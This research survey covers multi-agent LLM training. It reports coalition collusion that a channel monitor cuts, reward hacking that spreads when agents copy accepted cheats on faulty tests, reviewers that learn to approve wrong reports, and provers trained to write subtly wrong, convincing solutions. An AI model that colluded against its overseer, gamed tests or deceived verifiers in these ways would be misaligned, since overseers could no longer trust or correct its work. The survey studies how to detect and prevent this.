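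Changing what the agents can say gives better evidence of coordination than scoring their messages. In 40 paired tests with GPT-5.4-mini, a monitor read the private channel and reported any coalition planning to the whole team, which cut the coalition's advantage from 3.80 to 0.42. The tasks were the same with and without the monitor, so the private planning must have contributed to the advantage.

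Coalition advantage doesn't apply to a writer and a reviewer, because they have no teammates to exploit, but regret does if the developer replaces the team's objective with the overseer's outcome. In the earlier example of such a pair, regret measured from the starting outcome of 6 was 3.6 after the reviewer's phase and 10 after the writer's. *Colosseum* didn't train any of its models, so its results can't show whether joint training makes collusion more likely.

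### Cheating that spreads by example

Bad behaviour can also spread between models that have never trained together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or stop and report the fault.

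In an experiment by Vaid, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Because these groups formed as the teams worked and may have differed in other ways, Vaid also planted cheats in the record. After seeing one accepted cheat, 96% of GPT-5.6-Luna agents cheated, up from 44%. The rate for GPT-4.1 rose even more, from 9% to 86%, while GPT-5.6-Terra's went from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

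Even though an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw the cheats also cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

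The agents copied the cheat from what they had just read. Joint training did not cause this, because every model's weights stayed fixed. Most of the effect did not require a teammate. When Vaid presented the cheat as an agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with all 84 when it appeared as a teammate's work. The agents also did not need to coordinate, since each could pass the faulty test alone.

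The influence also faded when the conversation ended. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. A habit learned in training would survive a new conversation because it would be in the weights. Testers should therefore start each conversation with a trained pair from an empty history, or they may mistake imitation for an effect of training.

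### What studies of training have measured

No published study appears to measure collusion between two language models before and after they train in turn. The closest studies use one shared model, scripted partners or much simpler learners. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) compares pricing agents before and after a process that makes their collusion more stable, but that process rewrites their prompts without changing their weights.

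Luo and colleagues trained agents to stop approving work without evidence. They tested versions saved during training and found that mutual approval fell from 65% to 47% after four updates and 11% after six. They separately measured success on the agents' own tasks, which stayed between 86.5% and 89.3%. Although these agents shared one set of weights, the same measurements would suit a pair that might be learning to collude.

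They also paired a trained agent with an untrained one. The trained agent approved without evidence 8.5% of the time. Its untrained partner did so 69.0% of the time, close to the 72.5% rate when both agents were untrained. The trained agent's improvement therefore did not depend on its partner being trained.

Tran and Yu (2026) show in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* why a developer must also interfere with a pair's behaviour. They trained Qwen3-0.6B to set prices against scripted rivals, then paired the trained model with a copy of itself. To test for coordination, they duplicated a running market, forced one seller to cut its price in the duplicate, and compared how the other seller behaved in the two markets. Both markets used the same random draws, so any difference came from the cut.

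When paired with a copy of itself, a model trained against a rival that copied its last price earned 1.50 times the competitive profit, and a model trained against a rival that kept undercutting it earned 1.49 times. The first pair ignored a 10% price cut, so cutting was profitable, while the second pair matched the cut in full, so cutting lost money. Only the second pair was defending its high prices, and only four of nine training runs produced a pair that did so.

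Swapping partners can show whether behaviour belongs to one model or to the pair. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of simple Q-learning sellers, froze them and matched them with sellers from other pairs. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, sellers averaged 0.67 with their original partners and 0.13 with new ones, so the high prices were mostly a convention specific to each pair.

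However, unfamiliarity with a new partner can also cause a drop like this. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (Arslan, Kim and Xiao, 2026) compared sellers that always trained with the same partner to sellers that changed partners. In a version with simple learners, meeting a complete stranger lowered profits by 0.28 for sellers with a fixed partner and by 0.18 for sellers used to changing partners, on a scale from competitive to monopoly profit. The difference was too uncertain to establish that a fixed partner mattered, and much of the drop may come from meeting someone new. A swap test therefore needs a comparison that measures the effect of unfamiliarity alone.

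### A test for an alternately trained pair

Suppose a writer and a reviewer have trained for three cycles, with a shared reward of 1 for each approved report. The developer saved both models at every swap, so any version of the writer can work with any version of the reviewer. Each combination handles the same 1,000 assignments. A checker who knows the right answers marks every report, but these marks do not affect the reward.

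The scores below are invented. The writer always produces 600 correct reports and 400 wrong ones, and the reviewer always approves 570 of the correct ones, which keeps the arithmetic simple. The overseer gains 1 point for each correct report it receives and loses 1 point for each wrong one.

| Combination | Wrong reports approved | Pair's reward | Overseer's outcome |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting writer, starting reviewer | 80 | 650 | 490 |
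| Trained writer, trained reviewer | 320 | 890 | 250 |
| Trained writer, starting reviewer | 100 | 670 | 470 |
| Starting writer, trained reviewer | 120 | 690 | 450 |
| Trained writer, reviewer from an unrelated run | 140 | 710 | 430 |
| Trained pair, with the reports reworded | 140 | 710 | 430 |
| Starting writer, reviewer trained with that writer frozen | 160 | 730 | 410 |

Training raised the pair's reward by 240 and lowered the overseer's outcome by the same amount. This doesn't establish that the models coordinated, because the reviewer could have become lenient by itself. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes such a failure in a single model that both writes responses and checks them. The model can learn to approve almost every response, which raises the reward without improving the responses. In one run, the model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell by about 19 points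 over 400 training steps.

Pairing each trained model with the starting version of the other separates the two models' contributions. The starting pair approves 80 wrong reports. The trained writer gets 20 more past the starting reviewer, and the trained reviewer approves 40 more from the starting writer. If these effects added up, the trained pair would approve 80 + 20 + 40 = 140 wrong reports. It approves 320, so 180 of them get through only when both trained models work together. This is strong evidence that the models have adapted to each other. Unfamiliarity is an unlikely explanation, because a reviewer confused by a new writer would probably approve fewer correct reports too, and this one still approves 570.

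If the trained reviewer had approved 320 wrong reports from each writer, its leniency would be a general habit rather than coordination with its partner. The harm to the overseer would be just as great, so finding no coordination doesn't mean that the pair is safe. Repeating the comparison with the versions saved at each swap would show which phase introduced the problem.

The reviewer from an unrelated run, trained the same way with a different writer, approves only 140 of the trained writer's wrong reports. This suggests that the convention is specific to this pair. A result near 320 would be harder to interpret, because both runs might have learned the same convention or both reviewers might be lenient. Testing the second reviewer with the starting writer would help distinguish between these explanations.

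A third model rewords the reports without changing their content. Wrong approvals fall from 320 to 140, so the reviewer was apparently responding to the wording. The writer might, for example, use a stock phrase in reports it has not checked. The developer should also give the reworded reports to the starting reviewer, in case the rewording has made mistakes easier to spot. If rewording had made no difference, the models could still be coordinating through the choice or order of facts, which a paraphrase may preserve.

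The last row shows the result of one-sided training, in which the reviewer learned from the same reward while the writer stayed frozen. This reviewer approves 160 wrong reports, 80 more than at the start, so training on the reward makes it somewhat more lenient even when the writer doesn't adapt. After alternating training, the reviewer approves 320. If one-sided training had also led to 320, the reward would be the likely cause of the increase, and a different schedule would probably not help.

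For a fair comparison, both runs should give the reviewer the same number of updates and start from the same saved pair, much as Cahyono resumed the same saved conversations under different conditions. The developer could add a pair trained with spot checks frequent enough that honest review earns more reward than approving wrong reports. If the extra approvals disappear, the incentive to approve wrong reports probably caused them.

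With 400 wrong reports, the difference between 320 and 140 approvals is far too large to be sampling error. But the table describes one pair from one training run, and Tran and Yu's runs with identical settings ended in different behaviour. Supporting a claim about the training method requires several pairs trained from different seeds.

The models might also behave better if they recognise a test. *Colosseum* does not measure this, although it tries to make its tasks realistic. A developer can reduce the risk by mixing test assignments with ordinary work in the same format.

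## How to keep the pair's work understandable to its overseer

Tests can show that a pair has started to work against its overseer, but only after the training that caused it. A developer can also try to prevent this by rewarding legibility, meaning how easily a person or a weaker model can follow and check the work. A reward for correct results alone doesn't encourage legibility. Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, give the example of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which solved puzzle games while planning in an algebraic shorthand it had invented.

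### A verifier that learns to expect deception

In a prover–verifier game, a verifier tries to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, while a stronger prover tries to make it answer yes regardless of the truth. Their rewards agree when the right answer is yes and conflict when it is no. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, designed the game to be complete, meaning that some prover can convince the verifier of every true claim, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince it of a false one.

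In one task, the verifier had to decide whether a grid of 100 red and blue squares contained a blue plus sign, but it could examine only part of the grid. The prover saw the whole grid and sent a message. After training, this message gave the position of the plus sign, and the verifier looked there. If there was no plus sign, the prover sent the position of the most similar patch, and the verifier rejected it.

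Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and trained the prover further to fool it. The verifier still rejected every false claim. They ran the same test on a verifier whose partner had always been rewarded for helping it answer correctly, and that verifier rejected none. (These numbers fit specificity, the term in the caption, rather than precision, the label in the table, because a verifier that accepts every true claim can't have a precision of zero.) A helpful prover can signal the answer, so its verifier never has to learn to check. A reviewer trained with a helpful writer on a shared reward could have the same weakness.

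The game's rules also matter, because a prover that commits to a policy first does best by sending messages that give the verifier no information.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to school mathematics with models from the GPT-4 family. A large prover wrote solutions and a much smaller verifier scored them. For each problem, the prover received a helpful or a sneaky role at random. In the helpful role it had to explain a correct solution, and in the sneaky role it had to introduce a subtle flaw that changed the answer, without pointing out the flaw.

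Each round began by training the verifier to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones. The researchers then froze the verifier and trained the prover on different problems. Unlike in the alternating training described so far, both models went back to their original weights at the start of every round. Only the verifier's training examples changed between rounds, as the researchers added solutions from the latest provers to those from earlier rounds. This should make it harder for the pair to keep returning to earlier strategies, because each new verifier still trains on the misleading solutions from earlier rounds.

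Let d be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for all the solutions the prover wrote for that problem in that role. The prover's reward is

- d, if d is above zero and the solution suits the role
- −d, if d is above zero and the solution doesn't suit the role
- −1, if d is zero or below.

Here is what four invented solutions would earn in each role.

| Solution | Verifier's score | d | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
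|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Wrong | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct | 1 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | 0 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, a convincing wrong solution earns more than an unconvincing correct one. Kirchner and colleagues designed the reward this way so that being convincing would matter more than fitting the role. They also tried a reward that put the role first, giving the verifier's score to any solution that fitted it and −2 to any that didn't, but training went worse. They suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise the style instead of checking the mathematics. With the reward in the table, a very small model could easily tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones at the end of the first round, but by the last round it could do little better than guess.

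Over the rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier. The sneaky solutions also became subtler. An early one gave 45 + 90 as 110 and three hours as 150 minutes. A later one correctly found that two flatmates had 1,150 square feet to paint, but divided that by the 400 square feet a gallon covers and got 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it charged them for four gallons instead of three.

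### What people could check

Kirchner and colleagues asked 75 people to judge solutions within 45 seconds each, and collected 15,983 judgments. They also trained a comparison prover only to give correct answers. Its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, and people judged them more slowly and less accurately than solutions from the untrained prover. After training with the verifier, the helpful prover solved many more problems than the untrained prover, and its solutions were just as easy to judge.

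People also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes. This result comes from a pilot study in which 10 people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected it. If the result holds, it is worrying because the two roles share one set of weights, so the model that writes clear solutions can also write convincing false ones if its instructions change.

The results depended on the verifier's size. Training went similarly with verifiers trained with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a verifier trained with a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and produced a weak prover whose solutions were hard to follow. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well, but its solutions were also hard to follow, and the verifier didn't become more robust from round to round.

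Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check the work at all, while a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They did not rule out poorly chosen training settings as another explanation, though. If their explanation is right, a copy of the writer is a bad choice of reviewer for this kind of training.

Within the workable range, larger verifiers were harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers solely to attack the verifiers from each round. After the initial round, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size, but some kept succeeding until round 4 against a verifier a thousandth of its size.

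### The cost in accuracy, and a separate translator

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness. Its accuracy was about 60%, compared with about 80% for the other prover, according to Kim and Lee (2026) in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax.

Whether legibility is worth the lost accuracy depends on how much harm a missed mistake does. Suppose one model gets 80 of 100 answers right and a more legible model gets 60 right. The overseer accepts every right answer, but catches only half of the first model's wrong answers and 90% of the second's. It therefore accepts 10 wrong answers from the first model and 4 from the second. The legible model gives up 20 right answers to avoid 6 accepted mistakes, so it is better when accepting a wrong answer does more than 20/6, or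 about 3.3, times as much harm as accepting a right answer does good.

Kim and Lee try to avoid the tax by dividing the work between a solver and a translator. They first train the solver only for correctness and freeze it. The translator then rewrites each solution in a form that a verifier can check, keeping the solver's answer. A second, sneaky translator receives the right answer and tries to argue for a wrong one. The verifier trains on the output of both translators.

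With Llama-2-7b as the solver and translator and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, the solver scored 57.0% on school mathematics and the translated solutions scored 56.9%. In a version of the original game, one model both solved the problems and explained its solutions, and it scored 22.3%. Kim and Lee acknowledge that some of this gap may arise because that model had to write its explanation without reasoning about the problem first.

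The evidence that the translator solves the accuracy problem is stronger than the evidence that it solves the legibility problem. Kim and Lee noticed that its solutions became shorter and better organised, but they did not ask people to check them.

The reward also gives the faithful translator an incentive to make the solver's mistakes persuasive, so the overseer must rely on the verifier to catch them. The translator gets −2 if it changes the solver's answer or if the verifier's score is no higher than the group's average. Otherwise, it gets the number of standard deviations by which the score exceeds the average, made negative if the solver was wrong. Each group has only four solutions, so a score can't be more than 1.73 standard deviations above the average. When the solver is wrong, a translation that the verifier scores above average therefore gets at least −1.73, which is better than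 −2.

### Letting a weaker model take over

Tandem training makes a strong model write for a weaker one that may have to continue the work at any moment. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) calls the strong model the senior and the weak one the junior. Both models read the same unfinished answer, and a coin toss decides which of them writes each new word. If the finished answer is correct, training makes the senior more likely to write that way, while the junior stays frozen.

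Suppose the problem is to find the price of tickets for two adults and three children, when an adult pays 8 dollars and a child pays half. If the senior starts with a private shorthand such as "2A+3C/2", the junior might misread it when it has to continue. If the senior writes "Two adults pay 16 dollars and each child pays 4", the junior can easily work out that three children pay 12, for a total of 28. The senior can't count on finishing a thought itself, because the chance that it writes ten particular words in a row is only 1 in 1,024.

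West and colleagues used a version of Llama-2-7b fine-tuned on school mathematics as the senior and the ordinary chat version as the junior. Before tandem training, the senior used a special notation for calculations in 99% of its answers. After 20 updates, it no longer used the notation. Its accuracy fell from 39% to 33%, still above the junior's 24%. When the junior worked in German, French, Serbian or Bulgarian, the senior switched from English to that language within 50 to 80 updates.

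Training the senior alone by the same method left the notation at 99%, so working with the junior removed it. However, the senior may have learned partly by imitation, because the main experiments did not mask the junior's words. Training the senior alone also lowered its accuracy from 40% to 34%, which suggests that the learning method caused most of the loss in accuracy. That method discarded failed answers, so the senior learned mainly from easier problems. In further experiments, where the junior's words had less weight and the senior also learned from failures, the loss in accuracy shrank and the notation still disappeared.

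### Tandem training with GRPO

Jiao and colleagues combined tandem training with GRPO and masked the junior's tokens. Their senior and junior began as identical copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, so the junior preserved the senior's original way of reasoning. They kept the word-by-word coin toss because a senior that handed over only at the end of a sentence could stay in control by never ending one. Because long formulas contain few word boundaries, they also tossed the coin after any 32 tokens without a word boundary.

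The table shows the share of competition mathematics problems solved at least once in four attempts, by the senior alone and by the senior taking turns with the junior at every paragraph break. It compares tandem training with ordinary GRPO and with GRPO plus a KL penalty towards the same original model.

| Training | Alone | With the junior | Share of solo score kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GRPO | 55.6% | 52.4% | 94.3% |
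| GRPO, weak KL penalty (0.001) | 55.2% | 52.1% | 94.3% |
| GRPO, strong KL penalty (0.1) | 50.2% | 49.2% | 98.0% |
| Tandem training | 54.9% | 54.7% | 99.8% |

Tandem training barely lowered the senior's score when it worked alone, and raised the score by 2.3 points when it worked with the junior. A problem-by-problem comparison of the two methods on three of the four test sets found a gain of 1.9 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance differences between problems. The comparison doesn't account for differences between training runs.

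The evidence that the senior became easier to follow is weaker. Jiao and colleagues measured how well the junior could predict each token the senior wrote. Converted to a typical probability, the results were about 88% after GRPO and 89% after tandem training. A GRPO model stopped at the same step as the tandem-trained model did slightly better than it on this measure but solved fewer problems.

A successful handover also doesn't prove that the junior understood the senior's work. Jiao and colleagues point out that the two may have divided the task, corrected each other's mistakes or reasoned partly independently. The junior in these tests had also trained with the senior, so the results don't show whether other weak models could take over as easily.

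### How the approaches differ

| | Prover–verifier game | Game with a separate translator | Tandem training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stays frozen | The verifier while the prover trains, and the prover while the verifier trains | The solver throughout; the verifier and translators take turns | The junior throughout |
| What earns the reward | Solutions that suit the prover's role and convince the verifier | Translations that keep the solver's answer and convince the verifier | Correct answers written jointly with the junior |
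| What could go wrong | The prover finds errors the verifier misses, and the sneaky role teaches it to deceive | The translator makes the solver's mistakes convincing | The senior adapts to one junior's habits, or works around its contributions |

All three methods need problems with known answers, at least in training. Only the games train a model to resist deception. A junior in tandem training never has to decide whether the senior is right, so it could continue a false argument as readily as a true one.

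These methods also need changes to suit a pair that trains in turn. West and colleagues suggest training the senior and junior alternately, but warn that the two may develop private codes unless something anchors their language. A safer design, which nobody appears to have tested, would keep a third model frozen for the whole run and let it take over at random from whichever of the other two is learning. The planner and the solver could still adapt to each other, but both would have to stay understandable to the frozen model, which never adapts to them.

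### Whether a weak model can stand in for a person

If the overseer is a person, these methods help only if people can also follow and check work that a weak model can follow. Kirchner and colleagues' main experiment supports this for school mathematics. But another of their experiments, which rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score, made the verifier more robust without clearly helping people judge the solutions. The human data again came from the flawed pilot, so this result shows only that making a verifier more robust doesn't guarantee that people will judge solutions better.

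*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested 12 models by showing weaker models increasing amounts of each one's reasoning and recording how often the weaker models reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to produce less helpful reasoning (correlation −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model but ranked eleventh for helpfulness. However, Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for helpfulness, so a capable model need not be hard to follow.

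They then asked weak models to judge whether reasoning was correct. In mathematics, the weak judges' accusations of error were more often justified when a model's reasoning had ranked higher for helpfulness, with a correlation of 0.90 for errors the researchers had planted and 0.87 for natural ones. For graduate-level science questions, the link disappeared once the researchers accounted for the length of the reasoning. A weak judge can't recheck a fact it doesn't know the way it can recheck a sum, so an overseer shouldn't assume that training on mathematics will make a pair's scientific reports checkable.

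Explanations that work well for training models can also be hard for people to follow. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) reports that reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 was the best material for training other models, but people found it the hardest to predict and understand and the most tiring to read. They found step-by-step reasoning generated by an algorithm the clearest, yet it improved the models least. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) describes user studies of these two kinds of explanation and two others, in which participants rated each example on five-point scales. Usefulness for training is a different measure from ease of checking, but these findings are a reason not to assume that an explanation that helps one reader will help another.

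Models from the same family as the one that wrote the reasoning may be especially poor substitutes for human readers. *CoT-X* (2025) found that reasoning was more useful to models from the family that produced it than to others. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), reading Llama's reasoning improved a judge's predictions of Llama's answers by 24.0 points, and of other models' answers by an average of 18.2. So most of the useful information was about the task, but some was specific to Llama. The junior in Jiao and colleagues' experiment was a copy of the model the senior was trained from. This makes it a good guard against drift, but its ability to follow the senior's reasoning is weak evidence that people could.

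The pair's explanations must also be honest. Kirchner and colleagues define legibility by whether a reader can judge a solution's correctness, regardless of how the model reached it, so a translator can write a legible proof of an answer that the solver guessed. A checkable solution isn't enough if the overseer needs to know why the pair chose a plan as well as whether it works.

A developer can test whether the weak model is a good substitute for people by planting errors in some of the pair's work from before and after training, then having the model and people check the same work. If the model misses fewer errors after training but people miss as many as before, the pair's work has become easier to check only for the model. The people should have a realistic amount of time, since work that is easy to judge in 45 seconds may not be the easiest to examine carefully.

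### Fixed anchors and independent graders

A developer who lacks the resources to include a game or a third model in every interaction can use simpler measures. One is to anchor the models' language with the KL penalty, although in Jiao and colleagues' experiment the penalty either didn't improve collaboration or lowered solo accuracy by more than five points, depending on its strength. Another is a fixed rule, such as rejecting messages that a language detector doesn't recognise as English. This can catch a switch to another language or to invented symbols, but not ordinary words that the pair uses with a private meaning.

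An independent grader can look for such meanings by reading the pair's messages and trying to explain or check them. It should come from a different model family, have no share in the pair's reward and see only what the overseer would see. An ordinary reward model won't do this without specific training. When Roytburg and colleagues compared answers that were all correct, the scores from three such models were almost unrelated to how much each answer's reasoning helped weaker models.

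The grader is safest as a monitor whose scores don't affect training, since the pair could learn to exploit its mistakes. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a prover only for the verifier's score, the share of its answers that were correct fell below 20%. A developer who uses a grader's score as a reward should combine it with a reward for correctness and keep a second grader whose scores aren't used in training. If the first grader's scores rise while the second's stay level, the pair is probably learning to exploit the first grader instead of writing more clearly.

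## What is gained by treating the pair as two agents

An independent grader is separate from the two models it monitors, but it is less obvious whether the models are separate from each other. When both earn the same reward and read every message, a sceptic can describe them as a single policy with two sets of weights.

### The case for one policy

For a problem x, a planner P writes a plan m and a solver S writes an answer y with probability P(m | x) × S(y | x, m). If one model Q writes both, the probability is Q(m | x) × Q(y | x, m), so the only difference is whether the same weights compute both factors. A large enough model could learn to write like P until the plan ends and like S afterwards, so it could do anything the pair can. On this view, alternating training improves a single policy one half at a time. Wan and colleagues take this view in their convergence analysis, where they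 treat the planner and the solver as "two blocks of a single agent".

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, add that passing messages between models can lose information. Suppose a document makes clear which of four equally likely answers is right, but the first model tells the second only that the answer is one of two. An ideal reader of the document is always right, while an ideal reader of the message is right half the time. An ideal reader of the document can never do worse than a reader of the message, because it could write the same message and use that.

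A solver usually reads the problem as well as the plan, so it neither loses nor gains information. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) proves more generally that if the agents' private evidence contains no information about the answer beyond what they all know, no exchange of messages can add any.

Both arguments concern ideal readers. A real model often uses a long document badly and can improve by computing for longer, so a second model may help by picking out the relevant parts or by doing more work. But a single model could also do either of these itself. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) reports that a single model, playing every role in one long conversation, performed about as well as teams built on one base model, and cost less.

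### Where the description breaks down

The one-policy view relies on assumptions that often fail. Each failure raises a question that makes sense only for two agents.

| Condition | What the one-policy view assumes | Question for two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Each model has private information | Whatever one half knows, the other can use | What must each model tell the other, and does it? |
| The models have different rewards | There is one score to maximise | Could either model gain by changing alone? |
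| The models have separate owners | One developer can change both halves | What can each owner change, and would it want to? |
| A new partner replaces one model | The two halves always work together | How much of a model's skill carries over to the new partner? |
| The overseer sees only part of the exchange | Nothing passes between the halves that is worth inspecting | What do the models tell each other that the overseer can't see? |

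Two models can gain from communicating when each has information the other lacks. Suppose each sees one of two coin tosses and they must say whether the tosses match. Either model alone can only guess, but a single message lets them always be right. Real models may still fail to pool what they know. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this on Hidden Profile, a four-option task, by giving agents different parts of the evidence. Their debates did better than a pool of independent answers that used less computation, but worse than a control with mismatched messages and worse than random guessing.

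When the two models have different rewards, there may be no sensible total to maximise. In matching pennies, the two rewards always sum to zero, so a single policy trained on the sum would have nothing to learn. There is also a practical limit if one company owns the writer and another owns the reviewer, because neither can change both models alone, even if doing so might help everyone.

Treating the pair as two agents makes it possible to score each model separately by matching it with a new partner, which can't be done with half of a single policy. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched simple pricing algorithms that had not trained together, prices fell most of the way to the competitive level.

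The overseer's partial view is a less clear-cut case, because a single model's internal computation is hidden too. But an overseer can intercept or alter a message between the models, or question one while the other is absent, and can do none of this with a plan that exists only inside one model.

The number of sets of weights doesn't determine whether a pair is better treated as one agent or two. Two copies of one model can have different information and different owners, and two unrelated models can behave as one policy. The two-agent view can be useful even when every assumption in the table holds, because a joint score doesn't show whether one agent is lazy and leaves the work to the other.

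### Whether two trained models beat one

Even if one model could learn everything a pair can, the pair might learn it faster. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (Su and Wu, 2026) analyses how many examples each approach needs when a response has several parts, each with its own reward. If the parts are independent, the number the multi-agent approach needs depends mainly on the hardest part. If a later part's reward depends on earlier parts, the difficulties accumulate and the advantage over a single model shrinks. A solver's success depends heavily on its plan, so this theory only modestly supports splitting planner and solver into two agents.

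Wan and colleagues compared *ReMA* with two kinds of single model trained by reinforcement learning. One answered without planning first, and the other planned and then answered in the same response, making it the one-policy version of the pair. The table shows average accuracy over seven mathematics test sets and two tests of judging which of two responses is better.

| Task and model | Untrained | One model, answer only | One model, plan then answer | *ReMA* |
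|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mathematics, Llama-3-8B | 20.05% | 25.45% | 25.58% | 26.73% |
| Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 35.89% | 33.32% | 35.55% | 36.97% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 50.24% | 50.48% | 50.84% | 53.09% |
| Judging, Llama-3.1-8B | 60.39% | 67.41% | 67.02% | 68.31% |
| Judging, Qwen2.5-7B | 68.47% | 71.15% | 72.44% | 70.22% |

*ReMA*'s largest gain over the better of the two trained single models is 2.25 points, for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, and it comes from very few problems. The average gives every test set equal weight, whatever its size. *ReMA* solved three more of the 30 problems from one competition and two more of the 40 from another, and these five extra answers account for 2.14 of the 2.25 points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, it solved 10 fewer than the single model that planned first.

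The judging result depends on how the researchers divided the data. When the same instruction could appear in both the training and the test set, the Qwen pair scored 74.72% and the better trained single model 71.03%. With the stricter division used in the table, which kept instructions separate, the pair lost by 2.22 points. The stricter division is the better test of whether the skill generalises.

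The two methods didn't have equal resources either. *ReMA* compared two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model with a single copy. For mathematics with Qwen, the single models made six passes through the training data, while the pair's settings were four passes and ten update cycles. The pair also trained on problems chosen for medium difficulty. Wan and colleagues tuned the number of passes for each method on validation data, but that doesn't equalise the computation.

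Li and colleagues ran a more informative comparison with *EviDARL*. They trained a single policy both to extract evidence and to answer, first with rewards only for correct answers and correct formatting, then with detailed rewards comparable to the pair's.

| Training with Qwen3-8B | Two-table questions | Three-table questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| One policy, simple rewards | 57.92% | 48.04% |
| One policy, detailed rewards | 61.99% | 57.84% |
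| Two agents, detailed rewards | 70.59% | 61.76% |

The percentages imply 221 two-table and 102 three-table questions. The pair answered 42 more questions correctly than the single policy with simple rewards. Detailed rewards account for 19 of these, and the other changes account for the remaining 23. Only four of those 23 are three-table questions, so the evidence for an advantage on the harder questions is weak.

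The pair's evidence was also better. A judging model rated it sufficient for about 69% of all two-table questions, compared with 52% for the single policy with detailed rewards. This fits the explanation that one policy struggles to learn two different jobs from two different rewards.

But the pair had two adapters of 87.3 million weights each. Li and colleagues don't give the size of the single policy's adapter, its number of training steps or how they tuned it, so extra capacity could explain part of the gap. Generating more text at test time is a less likely explanation, because the pair also beat Table-R1, a single model that reasons at length before answering, while generating 523 tokens per question instead of 1,821.

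### Comparisons that control more of the differences

A pair makes several model calls where one model might make one, so a fair test has to give the single model a similar number of tokens. If a prompt has 200 tokens and a response 800, one answer uses 1,000. When two models each answer, read the other's answer and answer again, the four calls use 4,000 tokens and reading the two messages adds 1,600. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes counting tokens this way, which makes the fair comparison a single model that answers five or six times and takes a majority vote.

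The choice of baseline can reverse a result. In one study that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited, single answers were right 67.0% of the time and debates between five agents 71.5%, an apparent gain of 4.5 points. But a majority vote among the agents' opening answers was right 74.7% of the time, so the debate had made the group less accurate. Across the audit's nine studies, teams averaged 4.2 points below single models that could sample several answers or had a matched budget.

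Tran and Kiela gave single models and teams of models the same number of reasoning tokens to answer questions that require linking several facts. With 500 tokens on one set of questions, a DeepSeek model scored 38.3% alone, and the best of five kinds of team scored 33.2%. Across models and question sets, the single model was best or statistically tied for best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning. The teams were prompted but not trained together, so the results don't show what joint training could add.

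Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, come closest to filling that gap. They trained three kinds of team on mathematics and programming, using Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. In the first, an evaluator could send a generator's answer back for another attempt. In the second, an aggregator combined three independent answers. In the third, an orchestrator wrote a plan, three workers attempted the problem and a synthesizer wrote the final answer.

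They also trained one model alone, with the same settings and planned number of steps, and used it in every role of each team. This model matched or beat the jointly trained teams in the second and third arrangements. Only the evaluator and generator, trained with separate adapters, beat it, in mathematics at all three sizes and in programming at the two smaller ones.

Each response in mathematics could have at most 5,120 tokens, and the pair's success came, unexpectedly, from the evaluator learning to send back attempts that hit this limit before finishing. It rarely got a finished but wrong answer corrected. At the two larger model sizes, a fixed rule that retried every unfinished attempt worked about as well as the trained evaluator, and letting the single model write responses two or three times as long closed most of its gap with the pair.

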